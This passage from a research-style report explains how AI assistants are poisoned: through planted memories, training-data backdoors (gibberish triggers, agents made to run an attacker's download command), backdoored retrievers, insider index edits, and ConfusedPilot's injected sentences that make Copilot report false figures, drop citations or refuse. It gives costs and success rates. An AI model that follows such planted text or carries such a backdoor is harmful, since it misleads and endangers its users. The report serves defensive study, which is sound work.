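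Scores of this kind are hard to set. The simulation uses a simpler scale, on which a note is too risky at 50 points. An unconfirmed note gets 25 points, plus another 25 if it contains a word such as "helpdesk" or "contact", so a true but unconfirmed note about whom to call at the helpdesk would fail. An attacker can also leave out "from now on" and state a false fact instead.

When a language model assigns the score, it can reject every note or give poisoned ones full trust. Sunil and colleagues tested this with 101 poisoned queries. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the system rejected all 23 notes that reached it, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 notes, all with a perfect trust score, and 54 of the 82 were poisoned. A second check at retrieval would have removed none of them, because it relied on the same scores.

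### Asking before saving

An assistant can also show the user each new memory and ask whether to keep it. This check is particularly useful against the "Summarize with AI" links, which a filter that screens outside documents will not stop because the request arrives as if the user had typed it. A user who asked for a summary and is then asked whether to remember a software company as a trusted source has a good chance of noticing that something is wrong.

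The question has to include where the note came from. "Emergency bookings: ABC Travel Support" looks reasonable on its own, but much less so next to the address of an unknown website. Kasabji recommends recording the source and date of every memory, letting unverified ones expire, and requiring a person to approve payments and contracts, so that a false note cannot trigger one on its own.

Most current advice depends on users inspecting the assistant's memories after they are saved. Copilot's settings, for example, let users read and delete what it has saved. But many people never look at such settings, as TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* observes. An assistant that asks for approval before saving a memory would reach those people too, but if it asks twenty times a day, they will soon click "yes" without reading. Developers could require approval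 only for notes that came from outside content, arrived through a link or concern money, contacts or trusted sources, and let the assistant save other notes, such as the user's preferred font size, without asking.

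## Poisoning the data that models are trained on

Unlike a note planted in one assistant's memory, text in a model's training data can affect every product built on that model, including private assistants that never search the web. Attackers therefore have a reason to poison training data, even though the route is much less direct.

First, a crawler has to fetch the page. Extraction software then strips out menus and program code, and filters discard pages that look repetitive, badly written or foreign-language. The developer mixes what is left into a corpus of billions or trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and pretrains the model on it, then applies fine-tuning and preference training, together called post-training. A planted text has to pass the filters, change the model's weights and have an effect that outlasts post-training. Most experiments cover only one or two of these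 steps, so the evidence has to be pieced together from separate studies.

### Expired domains and timed edits

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an outsider could do this and describes two methods that do not require guessing what a crawler will collect.

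One attack targets large image datasets whose publishers distribute only a list of web addresses and captions, leaving anyone who trains on the dataset to download the images later. By then some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys one can serve any image from the old address. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60. For LAION-400M that is about 40,000 images, at roughly 0.15 cents each. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets they examined. The older datasets were generally the cheapest to poison because more of their domains had expired.

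These prices apply to images. Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most open text corpora, stores the pages themselves, so buying a domain today doesn't change the copy archived last year.

The second method uses Wikipedia, which is free to edit. Editors revert vandalism within a few minutes on average, so a false edit made at a random moment will rarely end up in a training set. But developers usually download an official snapshot of the whole site, and the program that made these snapshots went through the articles in a fixed, documented order, so an attacker could predict to the minute when it would reach a given article. A false sentence added just before that moment would stay in the snapshot even if an editor removed it from the live page soon afterwards.

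*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) cites a conservative estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in this way. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the training data for the OLMo models, so the edits could have affected about 0.27% of that data.

Both methods have simple defences. The publisher of an image list can include a cryptographic fingerprint of each image, so that a changed image fails the check, and Wikipedia can randomise the order of its snapshots or delay them until editors have had time to revert malicious edits. The publishers of six of the ten datasets adopted fingerprints after Carlini and colleagues contacted them, so the 2023 prices are a poor guide to the cost today. The researchers knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time.

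### A fixed number of documents

Researchers used to state the amount of poisoned data as a share of the training corpus. This made large models look safe, because an attacker would have to supply a billion tokens of text to poison 0.1% of a trillion-token corpus.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. They pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

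The backdoor took hold at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The researchers counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity, or improbability, of the model's text by at least 50, and the poisoned models ended above 200.

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Backdoor learned from 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | Yes |
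| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | Yes |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | Yes |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | Yes |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the attack. Larger models may learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. If the pattern continues, poisoning will get easier as corpora grow, because an attacker will have more pages to write on and still need only a few hundred.

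In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned text from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples used in training.

They did not test whether alignment training removes the backdoors from their pretrained models, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. The nearest evidence comes from continuing to pretrain the German-switching model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor worked almost every time at first, then slowly weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how the poison had been mixed in, but three runs were too few to find a rule.

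It is also uncertain whether the number 250 holds for larger corpora or more complex behaviours. Commercial models are trained on trillions of tokens, well beyond 260 billion, and gibberish is about the simplest behaviour a model could learn.

### From a comment box to a training set

Souly and colleagues put their documents into the corpus themselves, so the probability of a document getting in was 1. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that probability for an attacker who leaves comments on other people's web pages.

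The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive for comment sections. To avoid posting on live sites, they replaced existing comments in the stored pages with their own questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the altered pages through the extraction software and filters that produced Dolma 3, an open training corpus.

| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
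| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

Once a comment is on a page, the filters are the step most likely to remove it. Basic rules on length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages, a check for English let through 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier let through 47.1% of what was left, so 5.5% passed all three. The planted text had little effect on this rate, since pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate of 7.2%. When Graf and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite the comments to get past the filters, survival did not significantly improve.

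The full product is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013

and an attacker who wants n poisoned pages in the corpus has to try n / 0.0013 pages. This estimate leans towards the attacker in one respect. The 3.4% counts every page with a comment section, including those that require an account. In the paper's breakdown by platform, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments had a form that anyone could use, or about 23%. If the attacker is limited to those, the product falls to about 0.03%.

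Moderation would lower it further. A real comment has to get past the spam filter and the site's owner, then stay up until the next crawl, while a comment swapped into a stored page bypasses these steps.

The choice of corpus matters too. Wikipedia makes up just 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so the timed edits that could have reached 0.27% of an older corpus may reach much less of a newer one. (The older figure counts tokens, which makes the two hard to compare exactly.)

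Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of planted text. Claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65% of documents, a trigger phrase attached to a harmful exchange in 6.7%, and gibberish in 1.2%. Rewriting would therefore ruin most of the documents that Souly and colleagues used, but it would usually let an ordinary false claim through.

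Attackers can't easily get text into training data by buying adverts. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in archived pages and found no text adverts, because the adverts load only when a browser opens the page. Even when they loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, none of the text they could extract came from an advertiser.

### What post-training leaves behind

Graf and colleagues tested whether such comments would change a model by pretraining small models on text that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then fine-tuned the models on clean instructions and measured how often each model preferred the favoured name on new questions. The table gives the shift from a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, for two amounts of poison.

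| Model size | 0.1% poison: before → after tuning | Effect left | 0.001% poison: before → after tuning | Effect left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 → 7.4 | 40% | 3.0 → 1.8 | 60% |
| 150 million | 20.1 → 5.6 | 28% | 4.7 → 3.1 | 66% |
| 260 million | 19.6 → 4.9 | 25% | 6.5 → 4.2 | 65% |
| 709 million | 20.7 → 0.9 | 4% | 11.1 → 1.5 | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 → 2.6 | 14% | 11.2 → 2.3 | 21% |

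Before tuning, the larger models picked up the bias at least as well as the smaller ones, but tuning then removed most of it. At 1.3 billion parameters, a hundred times as much poison left almost the same small shift (2.6 points, compared with 2.3). The scores come from 20 test questions for each of three pairs of names, so differences this small may be noise.

The planted text in these runs looked like a chat between a user and an assistant, so a filter could easily spot it. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels so that the text read like ordinary prose, the bias in the 1.3-billion-parameter model disappeared after tuning.

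Zhang, Rando and colleagues had earlier reached a more worrying result with larger models, of up to 7 billion parameters. They made 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus poisonous, then applied both fine-tuning and preference training. They tried four attacks:

| Attack | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Persisted, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating the prompt after a trigger | Persisted; above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than a hand-written extraction attack |
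| Preferring a product or a false fact, with no trigger | Persisted as a consistent bias |
| Obeying harmful requests after a trigger | No measurable loss of safety |

The gibberish backdoor persisted even when the poison was reduced to 0.001% of the training data, or a million tokens. That is broadly in line with the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

Two of these attacks matter particularly for retrieval. If a model produces gibberish whenever it reads a certain phrase, anyone who gets that phrase into a retrieved document can stop the system from answering. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that a publisher might do this to keep AI services from using its pages. The backdoor that makes a model repeat its prompt could expose any private documents the retriever has put in that prompt. Neither attack takes effect until someone delivers the trigger, and a planted document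 is a convenient way to do that.

The harmful-request backdoor failed, although the trigger still made the model's output visibly stranger. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suspected that their models were too weakly trained to learn such a complicated pattern. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since shown that a fairly complicated pattern can survive. They pretrained models to act as command-line agents, which carry out a user's request by running commands on the user's computer. The planted documents linked a trigger to a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server.

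They compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to get the agent to read, for example by placing it on a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which its own staff would type in their normal work. All post-training data were clean. The table shows results for the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, after each stage. A prompt counts as a success if the agent issued the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts.

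| Stage | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| Preference training | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on command-line tasks | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The later training stages barely weakened the backdoor. Without the trigger, the models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples and did as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests, so routine testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

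Allowing 32 attempts makes the attack look somewhat more reliable than it is. A success rate of 92.7% over 32 attempts is possible with an average chance of only about 8% per attempt. But an agent in daily use may well encounter the trigger dozens of times, and the attacker needs it to work only once.

The effect of Hu and colleagues' poison depended heavily on its wording. Documents that stated the rule as if it were a fact, in the style of a manual or technical note, gave the 92.7%, compared with 3.2% for fake transcripts of an agent obeying the rule. The researchers think clean post-training replaces the habit shown in the transcripts with new habits of response, but never contradicts the stated fact. If so, the more dangerous text is also harder to filter out, since it looks like documentation.

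Their results and those of Graf and colleagues seem to conflict on the effect of model size. For the company-name trigger, success after all three stages rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion, whereas Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect. The difference between the poisoned behaviours could explain this. A general preference for Boeing affects answers on ordinary subjects, which clean tuning can reshape, while a rule about a rare trigger is not exercised by the clean data. That doesn't explain why Zhang, Rando and colleagues saw an untriggered bias persist. They used different tuning data and larger models, and nobody has yet separated these causes.

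The agent experiment also used a large number of poisoned documents, about 500,000, or 0.1% of the corpus. Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts with the rare string only. With 2,500 documents, the finished agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, but that run used a single random seed, and a run with 20 times as many documents had a lower rate, 0.8%. A few thousand documents can evidently make a complex behaviour appear occasionally, but 250 may not be enough to make one reliable.

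### Deliberate poison in public crawls

Some people already feed crawlers misleading text on purpose, mostly to protest against AI companies that collect their work. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of these protesters' tools in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. Crawler tarpits such as Nepenthes generate endless linked pages to waste a crawler's time. Poison Fountain, a service that website owners can connect to their sites, supplies crawlers with plausible text and code containing deliberate mistakes. Annotators found at least one mistake, such as a false fact or broken logic, in 219 of 322 samples.

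In the six monthly Common Crawl archives from January to June 2026, the researchers found 564 distinct documents from three sites disclosed on Reddit. Of these, 495 came from Nepenthes, 55 from a tarpit built by a blogger, and 14 from Poison Fountain. The tools' developers ran all three sites. Another 4,353 documents came from two sites belonging to the developer of Iocaine, another tarpit. The one independent Poison Fountain site they checked did not appear in the archives.

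A page in the archive does not necessarily enter a training set. FineWeb, a widely used corpus, draws on Common Crawl archives up to June 2025. The researchers searched the portions from two monthly crawls that had captured 36 Nepenthes pages, and found one Nepenthes page among more than 443 million documents. FineWeb's language filter scored that page, which is nonsensical, as English with 98.5% confidence.

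They also ran samples of the tools' output through three public filtering systems for text, with unfiltered crawl pages for comparison.

| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages, generated from web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Unfiltered crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The differences between the columns are much larger than those an attacker could hope to gain by careful wording. They also have little to do with truth. For a tarpit that the researchers rebuilt, ending each paragraph with a full stop raised survival under FineWeb's filters from 16.4% to 91.9%. Poison Fountain's code passed StarCoder2's filters 93.6% of the time, against 95.0% for real code from GitHub, and two-thirds of the samples that passed were defective. (StarCoder2 collects code from repositories, so somebody would first have to upload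 the bad code to one.)

Nobody has shown that any of this material changed a model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not train a model on it, and scattered mistakes are a weaker training signal than 250 documents that all teach the same response. Their finding is more useful for confirming, on real crawls, that generated text from strangers gets into the archive and occasionally into a finished corpus.

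### Fine-tuning sets and downloaded retrievers

Fine-tuning sets are far smaller than pretraining corpora, and fewer people handle an example before it reaches the model. Developers often buy the examples from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could get hired as a contractor, but researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less than poisoning through the web. Poisoning the data this way would probably be harder for a stranger than posting a comment, since companies often check fine-tuning data by hand.

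When an attacker does get poisoned examples into fine-tuning data, their number again matters more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the same number of poisoned examples still succeeded about as often. The model behaved normally on requests without the trigger. They repeated the result with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Diluting a suspect batch with more clean examples would therefore probably give a company little protection.

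The attacker's examples also enter late in training, so their backdoor has to survive less further training than one planted in pretraining, and possibly none if the examples are in the last fine-tuning set.

An attacker can train a poisoned retriever and give it away instead of tampering with anyone else's training data. Many developers download an embedding model from a public hub such as Hugging Face and use it without retraining. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, studied this attack on systems that look up example code before writing new code. Their attacker publishes a retriever that works normally except that it has learned to link a common word in the question, such as "file", to a particular name in the code. The attacker also gets a few insecure code samples containing that name into the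 collection the system searches, perhaps by posting them on GitHub.

The planted samples made up less than 0.05% of the collection. The poisoned retriever ranked them in its top five for 51% of the targeted questions, and more than 40% of the code that GPT-4o and DeepSeek then wrote was insecure. The attack had a similar success rate when the attacker had not seen the collection and had to prepare the attack on public code. With an earlier method, planted samples reached the top five in only about 1% of cases.

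PoisonedRAG needs no control of the retriever, but its attacker has to know the question and write texts for it. The retriever's backdoor works for every question that contains a common word, but only if the developer chooses the poisoned retriever from among many on offer and also collects the insecure code. Li and colleagues assume that both happen, so the 51% doesn't measure how often a developer would download such a model.

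### One public post against 190,000 pages

The figures so far allow a rough comparison between writing to an index and writing to a training set. With 250 documents as the target and 0.0013 as the chance that each attempt ends up in the corpus, the attacker has to try

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages

and then wait for a crawl, a training run and a release, none of which the attacker can schedule. A text meant for a search service may need a single public post, which can cost about a dollar and appear in an answer within hours.

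The 190,000 needs some care, because it counts pages visited and not comments posted. Only 3.4% of those pages have a comment section, and a program can skip the rest. The number of comments is 250 / (0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300. Other assumptions push the number of pages up or down:

| Assumption | Chance per page | Pages needed for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Graf and colleagues' estimate | 0.13% | 190,000 |
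| Only comment forms open to anyone | 0.03% | 820,000 |
| Filters that keep 0.2% of pages, as DCLM's did with unfiltered crawl pages | 0.005% | 5.1 million |
| Direct access to the finished dataset | 100% | 250 |

Graf and colleagues consider between 100,000 and a million pages feasible with automated commenting. They are probably right about the volume, since comment spam has been around for a long time. However, the numbers in the first three rows don't account for moderation. If site owners and spam filters removed nine in ten comments before the crawler came, each number would be ten times as large.

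A bigger problem with the comparison is that the two attacks have different effects. The 250 documents train a model to produce gibberish when its input contains a trigger, which harms nobody until the attacker gets the trigger into that input. The public post makes a service repeat a false claim to anyone who asks about the subject. The documents also averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments had about 50 tokens of planted text each. No experiment has shown that 250 comments of that length would produce even the gibberish.

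A fairer comparison would use a false claim on both sides. The smallest dose that Graf and colleagues gave their 1.3-billion-parameter model was 0.001% of about 52 billion tokens, which is 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 comments of the usual length. At a success rate of 0.0013 per page, an attacker would have to try about 8 million pages to place that many comments. After tuning, this dose shifted the model 2.3 points towards one brand. In the Fudan experiment, a handful of articles on an invented concept were cited in an estimated 39% of answers within a week. Changing what a system says about one subject therefore takes far less effort through the index than through the training data.

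Poisoning training data has advantages that this calculation leaves out. A learned bias is present in every copy of the model and works without retrieval, so it can affect a company whose index admits no outside text. A backdoor may also go unnoticed until the attacker triggers it. These advantages make the method more attractive for sabotage than for promoting a product. A retrieved document may still override an ordinary false claim that the model has learned.

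An attacker who can write directly to the finished dataset, after the filters have run, avoids most of the difficulty. They need 250 documents instead of 190,000 pages, and can make them as long as those that Souly and colleagues used. If a company fine-tunes its own model on a few thousand support conversations, this access may be an ordinary permission on a shared folder. Hardly any outsiders have it, but employees and contractors do, and so does anyone who has stolen their passwords.

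## Stolen credentials and insiders

An employee with edit rights, or a thief with that employee's password, doesn't have to get text past a filter or a moderator, because the company has already authorized the account to change what its assistant reads. Experiments that set the entry probability to 1 are therefore realistic for these attackers. But most of those experiments only add documents, and such an account can usually make other changes too.

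### What legitimate access adds

In the parental-leave example, five passages in the index give the correct figure of sixteen weeks. Someone who can edit the passages can change sixteen to eight in three of them. In the rough model where every passage counts equally, the generator then gives the wrong answer 60% of the time, without any persuasive wording in the passages. If the attacker deleted all five instead, no passage would be left to contradict a planted one.

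An attacker can also change permissions, which is less likely to be noticed. Company assistants normally retrieve only documents that the person asking is allowed to read, so if an attacker removes the sales team's access to the handbook, the assistant stops retrieving it for that team. The personnel department, which is most likely to spot a wrong answer about leave, still gets the right one.

Attackers can misuse source labels in a similar way. TriShieldRAG, a layered defence by Mohanty and colleagues, ranks retrieved documents partly by a label recording each one's source. Anyone who can change these labels can make a planted document appear to come from an official source.

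An attacker who can write to the index itself can separate a text from its embedding. The question about leave had the embedding (2, 1, 0). An administrator can store a false passage with exactly those numbers, whatever its wording, and it will score 1.00. The same person can overwrite the handbook's embedding with that of the travel-expenses page, (0, 1, 3), which lowers the handbook's score from 0.96 to 0.14. The handbook is still in the index, word for word, so an auditor who reads the stored text will find nothing wrong with it. To catch the change, the auditor would have to compute the embeddings again and compare them. (An embedding can also hide data that somebody wants to smuggle out.)

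Replacing the retriever changes the ranking for every question, but the attacker normally has to rebuild the index as well, because embeddings from two different models are not comparable. Adding a rule that favours one folder is less work and may take a single line of code.

The generator receives the developer's standing instruction, often called the system prompt, with every question, so an attacker who edits it doesn't need the retriever to select anything. The attacker can also use the edit to instruct the generator to ignore particular retrieved sources.

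### Who can do what

The table shows a common division of rights, though small companies often give several of these roles to one person.

| Role | What it can normally change | What this adds to planting a document | Where the change shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary employee | Their own files and some shared folders | Can share a false file with chosen colleagues; can edit or delete true files in shared folders | File history, under the employee's name |
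| Knowledge-base editor | Official pages, their labels and their readers | Can falsify the page that everyone trusts, or hide it from some readers | Version history, under the editor's name |
| Service account or connector | Whatever the connected systems allow, often several stores | Can copy, overwrite or delete in bulk; can attach false source labels | Application log, under a program's name |
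| Database administrator | Stored text, embeddings and permission fields | Can change the index while the original documents stay correct | Database log, if someone has switched it on |
| Training engineer | Training data and weights; sometimes the retriever and system prompt | Can change behaviour that deleting documents will not undo | Code history and records of training runs |

A service account is an account that a program uses instead of a person, and a connector is a program that links the assistant to another system, such as a mailbox or a customer database. Both often have much broader access than they need. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report of Google's incident-response company, describes connections that only needed to read logs but had keys that also allowed editing or deleting stored files.

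The training engineer has the most lasting influence and needs few documents to use it, about 250 in the experiments with gibberish. But the engineer works through shared code and scheduled training runs, so more colleagues may see the engineer's changes than would see a database administrator's.

### How thieves get a login, and what it costs

Verizon (2026) found that 31% of breaches began with an attacker exploiting a software vulnerability. This was the first time in the 19 years of its breach report that such exploits had overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way in. The data cover incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Credential abuse is still the most common method in Verizon's data when every stage of a breach is counted, at 39%, according to Descope, which sells login software.

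Mandiant found a lower share in its own investigations. Stolen credentials were the way in for 9% of the 2025 cases where it could identify one, down from 16% in 2024. Software exploits accounted for 32%. The 9% understates how often intruders end up with a legitimate account, because Mandiant counts some of those cases in other categories. Voice phishing, at 11%, includes callers who pose as employees and persuade the help desk to reset a password or the second login step. In another 10% of cases, intruders took over access that a different group had already gained.

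An attacker can also buy access from a broker, a criminal who breaks into companies and sells the way in. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) gives the average asking price on five criminal forums. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports a far lower figure, which the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis took from the crime-prevention firm Darkweb IQ.

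| Estimate | Period | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid7, three forums | Second half of 2024 | $2,726 |
| Rapid7, five forums | Second half of 2025 | $113,275 |
| Rapid7, the RAMP forum only | Second half of 2025 | Almost $6,400 |
| Darkweb IQ | 2023 | About $1,400 |
| Darkweb IQ | 2026 | $439 |

The $113,275 figure is a poor guide to what a buyer would pay. Rapid7 added two forums to its sample in 2025, and one of them, DarkForums, had by far the highest asking prices. Sellers there can ask for any amount, whether or not anyone pays it. Even in the 2024 data, which was less extreme, a few expensive offers pulled the average up. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market* reports that 39% of the offers that year were between $500 and $1,000. A range from a few hundred to several thousand dollars seems reasonable for access to an ordinary company,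 but the evidence is thin, since two sellers posted 78.8% of the offers that Rapid7 analysed on RAMP.

In Rapid7's 2025 data, 42.9% of the offers that stated a privilege level were for a "domain user", roughly an ordinary employee's account on the company network, and 32.1% were for a "domain admin", who controls the other accounts on the network. A buyer with a domain user account could start with the access in the first row of the table of roles. A buyer with a domain admin account could probably get the access in most of the other rows by resetting somebody's password, unless the company keeps its index or training systems under separate logins.

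These prices are for companies that brokers happen to have broken into already. An attacker who wants to mislead one particular company's assistant may find no offer for it at any price, and would have to break in or pay someone to try. The open market may also be giving way to private arrangements. In 2022, the median time between a first break-in and the handover to a second group was more than eight hours. By 2025 it was 22 seconds, which Mandiant interprets in *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) as a sign that the groups now work together directly instead of selling access later.

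### How long intruders go unnoticed

In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 in 2024, though the time varied depending on who discovered them.

| Who noticed first | Share of cases | Median time to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 52% | 9 days |
| An outside body, such as the police or a security company | 34% | About 25 days |
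| The attacker announced it, usually with a ransom note | 14% | 7 days |

The last row would not apply to someone who quietly edits a handbook, because they don't send a ransom note. They are probably more comparable to intruders who try to stay hidden. Espionage cases went unnoticed for a median of 122 days, and 38% of all the intrusions went unnoticed for more than a month.

These times measure how long it takes to find the intruder, and finding an altered document may take longer. An investigator who discovers a stolen login needs logs to work out what the thief changed. Mandiant warns that companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days, while intrusions that used one stealthy program, BRICKSTORM, lasted 393 days on average. After that long, the records of the first changes would be gone, and the company might not know which version of a page was correct.

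Even an intruder discovered after a day would have had plenty of time to plant a document. In the Copilot experiments described below, a new document began to change answers within one to twelve minutes.

None of this shows that thieves have started poisoning indexes. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributes most successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures. Mandiant found data theft in 40% of its investigations. Intruders get the access needed to poison an index, but most seem to have more profitable uses for it.

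### One chat agent's tokens

In August 2025, thieves gained wide access through a single AI integration, Drift. Drift, a product of the American company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It needs access to these businesses' sales records, which many of them keep in Salesforce, an online customer database. Each business had therefore given Drift an OAuth token, a string of characters that lets one program act inside another without a password.

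A group that Mandiant calls UNC6395 broke into the supplier and took a large number of these tokens. It used them to export data in bulk from the customers' accounts with ordinary Salesforce command-line tools. It then used automated scanners to search the data for passwords, keys and more tokens that would open further systems. Google's threat researchers dated the exports to between 8 and 18 August and estimated that the theft could have affected more than 700 organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

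The customers' login protections did not help, because the token stands for a login that has already happened. Mandiant notes that such tokens often stay valid after the user logs out and don't trigger the second login step. In a customer's logs, the thieves would have looked like Drift exporting more than usual.

Published accounts describe the group copying records, and nothing suggests that it changed any. But Drift has to record new enquiries, so some of the tokens presumably allowed writing too. A thief with write access could have added false text to customer records or support cases, and any assistant that searched those records would have retrieved it. One theft would have put the same text into hundreds of companies' records, whereas an outsider using e-mail has to approach each company separately.

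An attacker can get into some databases without a stolen credential. In 2024, the security company Legit Security reported finding about 30 vector databases on the open internet that held company or personal data and required no password. A database left open like this usually accepts changes as well as queries, so a stranger would have had roughly the same rights as the database administrator in the table. The count can't support an estimate of how common the mistake is today, because it is two years old and covers only the servers that one team found and judged sensitive.

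### ConfusedPilot

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tests what an ordinary employee, the first row of the table, can do to Copilot for Microsoft 365. The team, at the University of Texas at Austin, used Copilot with documents stored in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system. Their attacker can create a document and share it with colleagues, but cannot change anyone else's files, type into a colleague's chat or tamper with the software.

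The name refers to the "confused deputy", an old problem in computer security in which someone who lacks a permission tricks a more privileged program into acting for them. Here the attacker isn't allowed to alter the sales director's briefing, but can supply documents that Copilot uses to write it.

In the example, a saleswoman named Eve wants her company to close its operations in a region where sales are good. She writes a false sales report that resembles the genuine one and shares it with the director. When the director asks about sales, Copilot presents both reports with a link to each, and the contradiction exposes her deception. The failure of Eve's plain false report fits the laboratory results for a single planted passage without persuasive wording.

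Eve then adds a sentence or two to her report. The table shows what each addition did and includes two attacks that rely on deleted documents.

| Attack | What the employee does | What Copilot answers | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims in the report that it overrides all others | Only the false figures, with a link | Takes effect after 74 to 406 seconds |
| 2 | Also asks for no citation, on privacy grounds | The false figures, with no link | 213 to 687 seconds |
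| 3 | Also marks the report as confidential | A refusal, although the true report is available | 284 to 712 seconds |
| 4 | Deletes the false report or its false content | Still the false figures, at first with a dead link | Lasts 39 to 74 seconds after the deletion |
| 5 | Asks about confidential text that its owner has just deleted | The deleted text | Lasts 143 to 183 seconds |

The first three attacks are indirect prompt injection from inside the company. The sentence worked wherever Eve put it in the report. PoisonedRAG's texts were each written for one question, but RoyChowdhury and colleagues argue that Eve's affect any question about the subject. The third attack is perhaps the most awkward for the company because it uses a safety feature against its own users. Copilot treated everything it had retrieved on the subject as confidential, including the genuine report.

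To time the attacks, the researchers put 100 to 500 genuine documents in SharePoint and added false ones equal to 1% or 10% of that number. The attacks took longer to take effect when there were more documents, which the researchers attribute to indexing. Once the first attack had taken effect, the second needed only 38 to 107 seconds and the third 57 to 138. The delay was also longer when the attacker could read only half of the genuine documents, 587 seconds instead of 336 in one case. The reason isn't obvious, since what Copilot retrieves should depend on the victim's access rights, not the attacker's.

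RoyChowdhury and colleagues report how long the attacks took but not how often they worked, so their results can't be compared with the laboratory success rates. The company and its documents were also invented. The result is important because an employee with no special rights got this text through a commercial product with its safeguards switched on.

### After the document is gone

Copilot answers from an index that it refreshes at intervals, so a deleted document stays in the index until the next refresh. Infosecurity Magazine's *New ConfusedPilot Attack Targets AI Systems with Data Poisoning* correctly reports that the attack "can persist even after the malicious content is removed", but the measured times are short. Copilot kept using a false report for an average of 42 seconds after the attacker deleted the whole document. When the attacker removed only the false passage and left the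 file in place, the effect lasted 74 seconds.

A victim has to ask the right question in that window. Suppose colleagues ask about regional sales ten times in an eight-hour day. The expected number of questions in any 42 seconds is then

10 × 42 / 28,800 ≈ 0.015

or about one deletion in seventy. An attacker would get far more from leaving the report in place for a morning and deleting it afterwards to hide the evidence. Even that hides less than RoyChowdhury and colleagues suggest. They say the dead link makes it impossible for the victim to identify the attacker, but in their own example the link still carries Eve's name, and an administrator could normally look up who deleted the file.

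The fifth attack may matter more in practice. Suppose a manager shares a confidential file with the wrong person, notices the mistake and deletes the file before that person opens it. For up to three minutes after the deletion, Copilot could still give the contents to someone who asked.

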